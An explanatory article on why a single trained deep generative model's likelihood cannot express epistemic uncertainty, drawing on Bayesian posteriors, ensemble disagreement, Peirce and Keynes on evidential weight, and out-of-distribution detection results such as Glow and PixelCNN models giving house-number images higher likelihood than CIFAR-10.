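# Why a single trained model's likelihood cannot reliably express epistemic uncertainty in deep generative models

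## What does a generative model's likelihood measure, and what is epistemic uncertainty?

A deep generative model is a neural network that represents the probability distribution its training data came from. People mostly use such models to produce new images, text or sound that resemble the training set. Many can also compute the likelihood of an existing input, which is how probable that input is under the learned distribution. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. A single likelihood does not represent it separately, even though a low value seems to suggest that the input is unlike the training data.

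### Density and log-likelihood

When data are continuous, as heights are, any exact value has probability zero. A model therefore assigns a density, which is probability per unit of the thing measured. Multiplying the density at a point by the width of a narrow interval around it gives the approximate probability of landing in that interval. For a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the density is

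log p(x|μ,σ) = −log σ − ½ log(2π) − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

The last term falls in proportion to the square of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the density is about 0.40 at the mean and 0.0044 at x = 3, and the log-likelihoods are −0.92 and −5.42. The gap of 4.5 means the density is about ninety times higher at the mean. Researchers work with logarithms because an image contains thousands of numbers, and their joint density is often too large or too small for a computer to store directly.

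A density, unlike a probability, can exceed one. A Gaussian with σ = 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its mean, which gives a log-likelihood of +1.38. Density also depends on the units, so recording heights in metres instead of centimetres adds log 100, or about 4.6, to every log-likelihood. A log-likelihood is therefore informative mainly when compared with others from the same model on data in the same format. A language model, by contrast, assigns probabilities to discrete symbols, so its log-likelihoods never rise above zero.

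### Maximum likelihood and the point estimate

Training usually means searching for the parameters θ that make the training data as probable as possible:

θ̂ = argmax over θ of Σ log p(xᵢ|θ)

For a Gaussian the answer is just the mean and standard deviation of the sample. A neural network has no such closed formula, so an optimiser adjusts its weights step by step. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that maximising the expected log-likelihood is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model:

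KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) = average over the data of [log p_data(x) − log p_θ(x)]

The average is taken over real data only. If the model gives zero density to something that does occur, the penalty is infinite. The formula has no term for regions where no data occur. Training lowers the density there only indirectly, because total probability must equal one and any probability the model places far from the data is unavailable near them.

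Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out that an unrestricted model trained to the limit would put an infinitely narrow spike of density on each training example and zero density everywhere else, including on new examples from the same source. Regularisation, which is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, prevents this, as do the limits of the architecture. How the density spreads between and beyond the training examples therefore depends partly on choices made in designing and training the model, not only on the data.

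Whatever the model's design, the optimiser returns one parameter setting, θ̂, which statisticians call a point estimate. Suppose a sample of five people and a sample of five thousand have the same average height and the same spread. Maximum likelihood fits the same Gaussian to both, so any new height receives the same log-likelihood from either fit. The fitted parameters do not indicate the sample size or which other settings would have fitted nearly as well. Deep models have many such settings. Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the difficulty to networks with far more parameters than training examples, for which several different settings may account for the same data.

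### How the main model families assign a likelihood

An autoregressive model splits an input into a sequence and predicts each element from those before it, so that p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) p(x₃|x₁,x₂) and so on. Each factor is a proper distribution over a single element, so the product is an exact likelihood. PixelCNN does this for images, pixel by pixel, and most large language models do it for text, token by token, where a token is a word or part of one.

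Normalizing flows also give exact values. A flow is an invertible function f that turns an input into a vector z of the same size, with a simple Gaussian distribution over z. The log-likelihood is the Gaussian log-density at z = f(x) plus a volume correction:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The correction accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around x.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) starts from a short hidden code z, drawn from a simple prior distribution p(z), and a network called the decoder turns the code into a distribution over inputs. The exact likelihood would require an integral over every possible code, which is intractable for a neural decoder. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies a distribution q(z|x) over codes that could plausibly have produced x, and training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

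log p(x|θ) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z,θ)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E_q, an average over codes from the encoder, measures how well those codes reconstruct the input. The KL term penalises code distributions that differ from the prior. Lai and colleagues show that the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO equals the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true distribution of codes given x. A low ELBO can therefore come from a poor encoding as well as from a low density, and the encoder was not trained to encode inputs unlike its training data. To tighten the estimate, researchers often use importance sampling, drawing many codes from the encoder and averaging the ratio p(x,z|θ)/q(z|x).

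Diffusion models learn to remove noise that a fixed process has added to the data in small steps. Lai and colleagues class them with VAEs because the standard derivation also optimises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. However, a trained diffusion model also defines a deterministic differential equation, the probability-flow ODE, that carries noise to data like a continuous flow. Duarte and colleagues note that this connection permits an exact log-likelihood. It is exact for the distribution that the ODE defines, but the computed value still contains error from the numerical solver.

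Generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network, produce samples but offer no usable likelihood.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a player who must choose among several roulette wheels without knowing the probabilities that govern each one. The player's ignorance of those probabilities is epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge. Even a player who knew a wheel's exact probabilities could not tell where the ball would land next, and this remaining randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, dice. A record of ten thousand spins of a wheel would remove most of the epistemic uncertainty about it but would not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty in the next spin.

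In a generative model, aleatoric uncertainty comes from variety in the data source. Photographs of dogs differ, so even a perfect model of them could not predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which distribution the photographs come from, and more photographs would reduce it.

The border between chance and missing knowledge depends on the model. If someone could measure the speed of the ball and the wheel precisely enough, some of the supposed chance would become missing knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat the distinction as a modelling convention in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that common uses of the distinction contradict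 one another.

Epistemic uncertainty has competing definitions. One defines it as disagreement among the models that the evidence has not ruled out, and another defines it by how many such models remain. These definitions conflict when only two models remain, one certain that an event will happen and the other certain that it will not. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum under the first definition and close to zero under the second. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, uses a similar case to show the conflict. Methods for deep generative models mostly measure disagreement.

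### The posterior and the posterior predictive

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about a model's parameters, θ, with a probability distribution. It starts with the distribution before any data are seen, called the prior, p(θ), and multiplies it by the probability of the training data D under each parameter setting. Rescaling the product so that it totals one gives the posterior, p(θ|D). Settings that fit the data well keep a large share of the probability, and if many settings fit about equally well, the posterior stays broad.

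To find how probable a new input is given everything in the training data, one averages its likelihood over all settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(x|D) = ∫ p(x|θ) p(θ|D) dθ

This average is the posterior predictive. The heights show what it adds. Let the standard deviation be a known 7 cm, let the mean be unknown, and let the prior favour no value of the mean. The posterior for the mean is then a Gaussian around the sample average with variance 49/n, where n is the number of people measured, and the posterior predictive has variance

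49 + 49/n

The constant 49 is aleatoric and reflects the real variation in human height. The term 49/n is epistemic, and it is 9.8 for the sample of five people and about 0.01 for the sample of five thousand. Maximum likelihood would have given a variance of 49 in both cases.

For a neural network the integral is out of reach, and practical methods replace it with an average over M parameter settings drawn from an approximate posterior:

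p(x|D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(x|θₘ)

Every setting θₘ is a complete generative model, so the draws form an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) also examines how much the M likelihoods for one input differ, which their average does not show. The paper distinguishes a Bayesian VAE from an ordinary VAE, which has a posterior distribution over the codes z for a given input but only a point estimate of the decoder's weights. A Bayesian VAE has distributions over both the codes and the weights.

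### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

Researchers usually test these ideas on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in which a detector trained on a large set of inputs from one source must decide whether a new input came from that source. In the unsupervised form of the task, the training data includes no class labels or examples from other sources. The detector computes a score for each new input, such as the negative log-likelihood, and flags the input as OOD when the score passes a threshold.

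The choice of threshold balances missed OOD inputs against false alarms on in-distribution ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution input. An AUROC of 80% means the detector ranks four in five such pairs correctly. Guessing gives 50%, and a value far below 50% means the detector usually gives the in-distribution input the more suspicious score.

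The experiments often use four datasets of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits and FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, both in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, both at 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers per image. Because the formats match within each pair, an experimenter can train a model on FashionMNIST and test it on MNIST, or train on CIFAR-10 and test on SVHN, without resizing the images. A person would hardly ever confuse the two datasets in either pair, so telling them apart looks easy.

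The idea of using density for it is older than deep generative models. Christopher Bishop, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), was concerned with why industry hesitated to rely on neural networks: nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error, and demonstrated a procedure for measuring novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The proposal was to fit a density model to the network's training inputs and to reject any new input whose density is too low. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with the first use of a generative model for this purpose, and gives the rule as a one-sided threshold τ on the log-likelihood:

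reject x if log p(x|θ̂) < τ

An engineer might set the threshold τ so that 95% of held-out ordinary inputs pass and the other 5% are false alarms. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls this approach novelty rejection, in which the system makes no prediction when an input falls where training examples are sparse.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) explains the rule by reasoning that OOD inputs should receive a low likelihood if the fitted density is close enough to the true one. The rule therefore needs the fitted density to be accurate at the new input, but the training set has no examples in the region of a truly novel input. By the same reasoning, better density models should make better detectors, and deep networks seemed to extend Bishop's method from sensor readings to photographs.

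## Why can one likelihood not show both how common an input is and how much the model knows?

An input can get a low likelihood because it is rare in a distribution that the model has learned well, or because the model has learned too little about inputs of that kind. A high likelihood can also be an accident of training, in a region where the data placed no constraint on the model. Bishop's threshold makes no distinction between these cases, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that detectors built on a single model's likelihood are unreliable for that reason. Their argument rests on four premises:

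1. Training by maximum likelihood returns one parameter setting, θ̂.
2. Many other settings fit the training data about as well.
3. Models with these different settings give similar likelihoods to inputs that resemble the training data, and they differ most on inputs that do not.
4. The value p(x|θ̂) depends only on x and θ̂, so it contains no record of those differences.

It follows that p(x|θ̂) does not show how far the training data settled the likelihood of x.

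Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato reason by analogy with classifiers, which often make confident predictions on inputs unlike their training data. Generative models use the same kinds of network and training, so there is little reason to trust their likelihoods more. The researchers call it a common misconception that a model avoids this problem by representing a density. A kernel density estimator, which places a small bump of density on each training example, may avoid it when the data have few dimensions, but this does not hold in general for deep networks.

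Premises 1 and 4 are true by definition, and premise 2 is hard to dispute for a large network. These three are enough to show that the likelihood leaves out the model's epistemic uncertainty. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and it supports the further conclusion that the spread of likelihoods across models can expose an unfamiliar input. Training pushes the models towards the same likelihoods where there are data. Elsewhere nothing pushes them together, but they may still agree, because networks with the same architecture may make the same mistake. Models can also agree because they are all correct. As Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note, perfect density models would all assign a low likelihood to an OOD input.

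### Two coins with the same odds

A coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and the prior is uniform over values of p from 0 to 1. One observer has seen one head and one tail. Another has seen 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails. For both observers, the maximum likelihood estimate and the posterior mean of p are 0.5.

The two observers differ once they predict two flips together. If they have seen h heads and t tails, the posterior predictive probability of two more heads is

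P(two heads) = (h + 1)(h + 2) / [(h + t + 2)(h + t + 3)]

| | One head, one tail | 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next flip, either method | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two heads, point estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two heads, averaged over the posterior | 0.300 | 0.2501 |
| Another head after one more head, averaged | 0.6 | 0.5002 |
| Ten heads in a row, point estimate | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| Ten heads in a row, averaged | 0.038 | 0.0010 |

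The point estimate treats the flips as independent, so it gives two heads a probability of 0.5² = 0.25 however much data there is. The observer who has seen only two flips must allow for a biased coin, and a bias towards heads would make two heads more likely. Averaging p² over the posterior gives the square of the mean plus the variance of p, so the result exceeds 0.25 by exactly the posterior variance, which is 0.05 for this observer and 0.000125 for the other. For ten heads in a row, the observer with two flips gives a probability almost forty times that of the point estimate.

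A marginal prediction gives the probability of one outcome, and a joint prediction gives the probability of several outcomes together. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that predicts whether a random person will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. Suppose its marginal prediction is 0.5 for each answer. If people are evenly divided, one person's answer does not help to predict the next person's, and each of the four possible pairs of answers has probability 0.25. If everyone would give the same answer but the network has not learned which, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have probability 0.5, and the mixed pairs have probability 0. More training data would remove the uncertainty only if everyone agrees.

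An ordinary network cannot express the second table, because the only way to get a joint prediction from it is to multiply its marginal predictions. A generative model with fixed parameters has the same limit. It treats two inputs x and x′ as independent draws, so their joint likelihood is p(x|θ̂)p(x′|θ̂), and the pair contains no information that the separate likelihoods lacked. A model with a posterior multiplies within each parameter setting and then averages over the settings. The result differs from the product of the two averages by a covariance:

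p(x, x′|D) − p(x|D) p(x′|D) = Cov over θ of [p(x|θ), p(x′|θ)]

When x′ = x, the covariance becomes the variance of the likelihood across the posterior. Disagreement among models about one input and the joint prediction for two copies of that input are therefore two ways to describe the same quantity.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under some technical conditions, the error of a joint prediction converges to the error in the posterior as the number of predicted outcomes grows. Someone who could predict long sequences perfectly would in effect know the whole posterior, including how wide it is.

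### The same log-likelihood from ten points and from a thousand

Continuous data behave in the same way. Suppose n numbers come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean μ, and suppose their average happens to be 0. With a flat prior, the posterior for μ is a Gaussian around 0 with variance 1/n. The log-likelihood of a new number x under a given μ is

log p(x|μ) = −½ log(2π) − x²/2 + xμ − μ²/2

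Only the last two terms depend on μ. Across the posterior, xμ has variance x²/n and μ²/2 has variance 1/(2n²). Their covariance is zero because the posterior is symmetric around 0, so

Var[log p(x|μ)] = x²/n + 1/(2n²)

At x = 4, the point estimate is μ = 0 for any n, so the log-likelihood is always −8.92. But the variance of the log-likelihood across the posterior falls from 1.6 at n = 10 to 0.016 at n = 1,000. With ten training points, models with means one posterior standard deviation above and below 0 both fit the data well, yet one gives x = 4 about 12.5 times the density the other does. With a thousand points, the ratio is about 1.3.

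The formula is also consistent with premise 3. With ten training points, the variance is only 0.005 at x = 0, in the middle of the data, and it grows with the square of the distance from there. If the variance always rises as the likelihood falls, then for a given training set the likelihood would at least rank inputs correctly by how uncertain the model is about them.

A model can assign two inputs the same likelihood even when the data support one of those values far better than the other. Suppose each record in the example instead has two independent measurements, each with standard deviation 1 and an observed average of 0. All 1,000 records include the second measurement, but only ten include the first. The fitted model gives the points (4, 0) and (0, 4) the same log-likelihood, −9.84. The variance of the log-likelihood across the posterior is 1.6 for (4, 0) but only 0.02 for (0, 4),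 because far fewer records are available to estimate the first measurement's average.

Averaging the likelihood over the posterior does not solve the problem, because the posterior predictive of a single input is still one number. In the original example it is a Gaussian with variance 1 + 1/n, which gives x = 4 a log-likelihood of −8.24 for n = 10 and −8.91 for n = 1,000. Having less data now raises the likelihood of this input, because the wider distribution places more density far from the centre. But nobody could recover the amount of data from the value, since a model fitted to 1,000 points also gives −8.24 for x ≈ 3.83. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato therefore consider the averaged likelihood unreliable for OOD inputs too.

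### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

For predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as class labels, a standard formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For an ensemble,

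entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information

The average entropy of the members represents aleatoric uncertainty, since each member on its own describes only chance. Mutual information is the rest of the total entropy, and it measures how far the members disagree. It also equals the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the ensemble's average. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this use of the formula and Smith and Gal with popularising it, both in 2018.

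Consider two ensembles of two models each, predicting between two outcomes:

| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both ensembles predict (0.5, 0.5) on average. In the top row, each model gives a fairly high probability to one answer, but the two models favor different answers. In the bottom row, both models predict (0.5, 0.5), which treats the outcome as a matter of chance. A single model always has a mutual information of zero, however little data it was trained on, because there is no other model for its predictions to differ from. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise concludes that a learner with one predictive distribution "pretends to have precise knowledge", so its epistemic uncertainty is zero.

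Mutual information measures disagreement, which is only one of the competing definitions of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a coin of unknown bias to show how it can understate ignorance. A uniform distribution over the bias is the usual way to represent knowing nothing, yet its mutual information is only 0.19 nats. The maximum, 0.69 nats, occurs when a learner knows that the coin always lands the same way up but not which way. Wimmer and colleagues also warn that the aleatoric term, the average entropy, is only an estimate based on the learner's incomplete knowledge, so it may be above or below the true level of chance.

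*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance instead of entropy to avoid some of these faults. For each outcome, the total uncertainty is p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability across models. This total is the sum of the average of p(1 − p) across models and the variance of p across models, which is the epistemic part. The disagreeing pair above has a total of 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic. For the two coins, the epistemic part is 0.05 and 0.000125, exactly the excess probability of two heads. Many researchers still prefer mutual information. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses it because it is common and works well in practice, while accepting that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be separated cleanly.

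Mutual information averages over every possible outcome. For a classifier, the outcomes are the labels it could assign to an image, so each image gets its own value. For a model of whole images, the outcomes are the images themselves, so the mutual information between images and parameters would describe the model as a whole. Assessing a particular image requires comparing the likelihoods that different models give it, as the disagreement scores for Bayesian VAEs do. Autoregressive models can use the mutual information formula directly, because at each step they predict one element from a limited list.

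### Peirce's beans and Keynes's urns

In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that a single probability leaves out the amount of evidence behind it. He imagined that someone has secretly taken a bean from a bag of black and white beans and hidden it under a thimble. An observer tries to judge its colour by drawing other beans from the bag, one at a time, and putting each one back. After two draws, one of each colour, the chance that the hidden bean is black seems about even. After a thousand draws, about half of them black, the chance is still about even, but the observer has far better reason to rely on it in a long series of bets. Peirce concluded that to describe a state of belief "not one number but two are requisite", one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it.

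Peirce argued against writers who treated probability as a degree of belief and thought that independent reasons for and against a claim should be added up. On that view, drawing twenty black beans in a row should produce the same belief as drawing 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones, because the excess of black is twenty in both cases. But anyone who saw the longer series would conclude that the two colours were about equally common. Peirce also gave a formula for the likely error of an estimated proportion. If the true proportion is one half, an estimate from ten draws has a 50% chance of being within about 0.11 of it, and an estimate from a thousand draws has the same chance of being within about 0.011.

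The economist John Maynard Keynes called the second quantity the "weight" of an argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In his account, probability reflects the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight reflects the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow will be calm, which lowers the probability of wind but adds to the weight of the evidence about it. Keynes's own example compared an urn holding equal numbers of black and white balls with one holding them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the argument for that probability has more weight when the proportion is known.

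Keynes denied that weight was the same as a small probable error, the measure Peirce had used. More evidence usually narrows an estimate, but it can also widen it. After a coin lands heads ten times in a row, the posterior variance of p under the uniform prior used earlier is 0.0059. If the next flip is a tail, the variance rises to 0.0093. The disagreement measures used for generative models follow the width of the posterior, so they are closer to Peirce's error than to Keynes's weight, and a surprising training example can increase them.

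Keynes defined weight but was unsure whether it mattered. He found it plausible that people should consider it when deciding what to do, but had trouble thinking of a clear example. He noticed that when people know little, it may be best to learn more, but he saw no principle for deciding when to stop. He still returned to the idea in the *General Theory*, in a chapter on investors' long-term expectations. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to a footnote there in which Keynes explains that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable" and refers back to the chapter on weight.

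### When is one probability enough?

Keynes's doubt also arises in modern decision theory. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the next flip of a coin is heads. If the buyer puts the chance of heads at 50%, the ticket is worth 50p to them, whether they have seen two flips or two thousand. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) explains that a decision maker who has the probability distribution of future data and a utility function can use standard decision theory to choose the best action. If the bet depends on only one future event, they need only the distribution for that event, regardless of how much evidence it is based on.

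The objection is correct for such bets, and a theorem by Wen and colleagues specifies when it holds. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a person who acts on an approximate prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected KL divergence from the ideal Bayesian prediction to the approximate one. The prediction has to cover every outcome that affects the reward, so a good marginal prediction is enough when only one outcome does. *Safe Probability* (2016) makes a similar point about distributions in general. A distribution that would predict some quantities very badly does no harm if nobody uses it to predict them.

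However, many decisions depend on more than one outcome. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally common types. One film appeals strongly to the first type and not at all to the second, and another does the reverse, so each has a probability of 0.5 of pleasing the user. Two milder films each have a probability of 0.62. A service that picks the films with the highest individual probabilities recommends the milder pair, which leaves a more than 10% chance that the user likes neither. The divisive pair would almost certainly include a film the user enjoys, so the marginal predictions lead to the wrong choice even in this one-off decision.

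The amount of evidence also matters when a decision can wait. Suppose a gambler can watch one flip of a coin before placing a £1 bet at even odds on the next. If the coin has landed heads once and tails once so far, the extra flip raises the probability of the same side coming up again to 0.6, so betting on that side earns 20p on average. With a coin that has landed on each side 1,000 times, the same strategy earns about a twentieth of a penny. The marginal probability of heads was 0.5 for both coins before the extra flip, so the gambler could not use it to tell which coin was more worth watching. A similar choice arises when a system can pass difficult cases to a person. An expert may already know the answer if the model only lacks data, but may do no better than the model if the outcome really is random. Wimmer and colleagues mention asking for human help in this way as one of the main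 uses of epistemic uncertainty.

Repetition makes the difference larger. Wen and colleagues consider a gambler with K slot machines who knows that all but one pay a prize half the time. The last machine either always pays or never pays, with equal probability, so the marginal probability of a prize is 0.5 for every machine. The best plan is to try the last machine once, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise switch to any other. Over 100 rounds, this plan wins about 75 prizes on average, compared with 50 from the machines with known odds. An agent with only the marginal probabilities cannot tell which machine is worth testing, and the time it needs to find the best policy grows in proportion to K.

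An agent that learns as it goes needs to keep track of its ignorance, even if it only ever makes marginal predictions. Someone who remembers estimating a coin's probability of heads as 0.5, but not the number of flips, cannot know whether another head should raise the estimate to 0.6 or to 0.5002. Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent that updates a fixed store of parameters from each new example, without revisiting old data, can predict almost perfectly only if the store retains almost all the information the data held about future outcomes jointly.

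Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, looked for the effect in real networks. They generated random two-class problems from networks with known weights, so they could compare each method's predictions with the true probabilities. A single trained network had an average KL error of 0.129 on one outcome and 1.367 on ten outcomes predicted together. An ensemble in which every member includes a fixed random function, to represent prior uncertainty, had the same error on one outcome but only 1.015 on ten. An ordinary ensemble, without the random functions, scored 1.356 on ten outcomes, barely better than the single network, so having several models does not guarantee that they will disagree usefully. Performance on a slot-machine problem correlated closely with the quality of the joint predictions but had no significant correlation with the quality of the single-outcome predictions.

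These problems had inputs with only two dimensions, and joint predictions may be less informative for inputs with more. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary finding by Wang and colleagues (2021) that marginal scores almost entirely determine joint scores in practice. The choice of inputs may partly explain this. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues note that when high-dimensional inputs are drawn at random, a joint prediction may have to cover a very large number of them before it reveals anything the marginal predictions miss. Two random photographs usually have little in common, so learning the label of one barely changes the prediction for the other. Far fewer inputs are needed when they are closely related, as in the rabbit and duck example, where both labels belong to the same drawing.

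## What likelihoods do trained models give to data unlike their training data?

In 2018 three research groups tested Bishop's rule on deep generative models and found that it could fail badly. The models often gave a higher likelihood to images from an unrelated dataset than to new images from the dataset they were trained on.

### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one Glow model, a type of normalizing flow, on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They computed likelihoods for held-out images from each model's training dataset and for images from a second dataset in the same format. They reported the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

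| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images, same dataset | Test images, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

The CIFAR-10 model gave images of house numbers (SVHN) a higher likelihood than the animals and vehicles it was trained on. On average, SVHN test images scored 1.075 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10 test images. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density ratio of about 10⁹⁹⁴. A Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, only about a third of a bit per dimension better than the CIFAR-10 model.

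The whole distribution of SVHN scores lay towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images could not account for the result. The gap persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CelebA images. A Glow model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a modestly higher one.

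Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in a PixelCNN and a VAE on both pairs of datasets, so the problem is not limited to flows. In Glow, the SVHN house numbers scored slightly lower than the photographs on the Gaussian term of the log-likelihood but higher on the volume correction, by enough to outweigh the difference. Yet when the researchers rebuilt the flow so that the correction was the same for every image, SVHN still received higher likelihoods.

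### What an AUROC of 7.5% means

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same reversal and measured how well the likelihood worked as a detector. They mainly proposed an ensemble, but also reported results for single models. The likelihood from a single Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 7.5% against SVHN, which means that a random SVHN house number received a lower likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 test image only 7.5% of the time.

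An AUROC this low also means that the likelihood separates the two datasets quite well, but in the wrong direction. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise the AUROC to 92.5%. But the same Glow model had AUROCs of 75.6% against CelebA and 93.8% against ImageNet32 (ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels), which the reversed rule would cut to 24.4% and 6.2%. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive therefore can't tell which rule to use.

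Other inputs left the detector close to guessing. Turning the CIFAR-10 images upside down gave an AUROC of 50.6%, although a person would easily notice the inversion. A VAE trained on FashionMNIST reached 42.3% against MNIST. Choi and colleagues found that this VAE reconstructed the clothes properly but made the digits barely recognisable, yet the numerical reconstruction errors were similar. These errors made up most of the likelihood estimate, so the estimate hardly reflected the difference in reconstruction quality.

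Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, came across the problem while studying how to train detectors on examples of outliers. Their density model was PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 15.8% against SVHN, 52.4% against CIFAR-100, 69.4% against a set of textures and 74.8% against photographs of places. A threshold that catches 95% of the SVHN images would also reject 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

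A single model's likelihood does distinguish unfamiliar data from data like its training set in some settings. In all three studies, it separated at least some kinds of random noise from real images almost perfectly. Choi and colleagues also trained a VAE on records of ordinary credit card transactions and tested it on fraudulent ones. The single model's likelihood reached an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 99.1% for a classifier that had seen examples of fraud.

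### The effect usually runs one way

Swapping the training and test datasets usually makes the problem disappear. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, as Bishop's rule requires, and that a Glow trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. Similarly, Choi and colleagues' VAE trained on MNIST had an AUROC of 100% against FashionMNIST, while the one trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 42.3% against MNIST. Testing only the easy direction would therefore have made the rule seem sound.

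Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's results differ from the earlier ones. Their VAE trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 57.4% against CIFAR-10, a direction that had worked for Glow. They described the likelihoods as "decent" when they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, where the earlier models had failed. The difference is hard to explain because they used a convolutional VAE and set out to follow the same protocol as the earlier studies. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, their VAE reached 55.7%, which is also close to guessing, while the VAE of Choi and colleagues scored below 50%.

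These disagreements weaken any claim that a particular kind of model always gives high likelihoods to a particular dataset unlike its training data. VAE scores may be especially fragile, because they also depend on the encoder. The evidence for flows and PixelCNN-type models on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is much more consistent.

### Simple images score high

The datasets that receive unexpectedly high likelihoods tend to contain simple images. The house numbers in SVHN have large areas of similar colour, and MNIST digits sit on an empty black background. Nalisnick and colleagues tested an extreme case, a uniform grey image, on their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, a far higher likelihood than any of the real datasets received, while random noise scored 15.773. Fading the colours of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards grey also raised their likelihood.

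Serrà and colleagues compared likelihoods across twelve datasets in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest average likelihood to images of a single colour, followed by handwritten characters from Omniglot, then MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and, in sixth place, CIFAR-10 itself. Faces, varied photographs and traffic signs ranked lower, and random noise was last by a wide margin.

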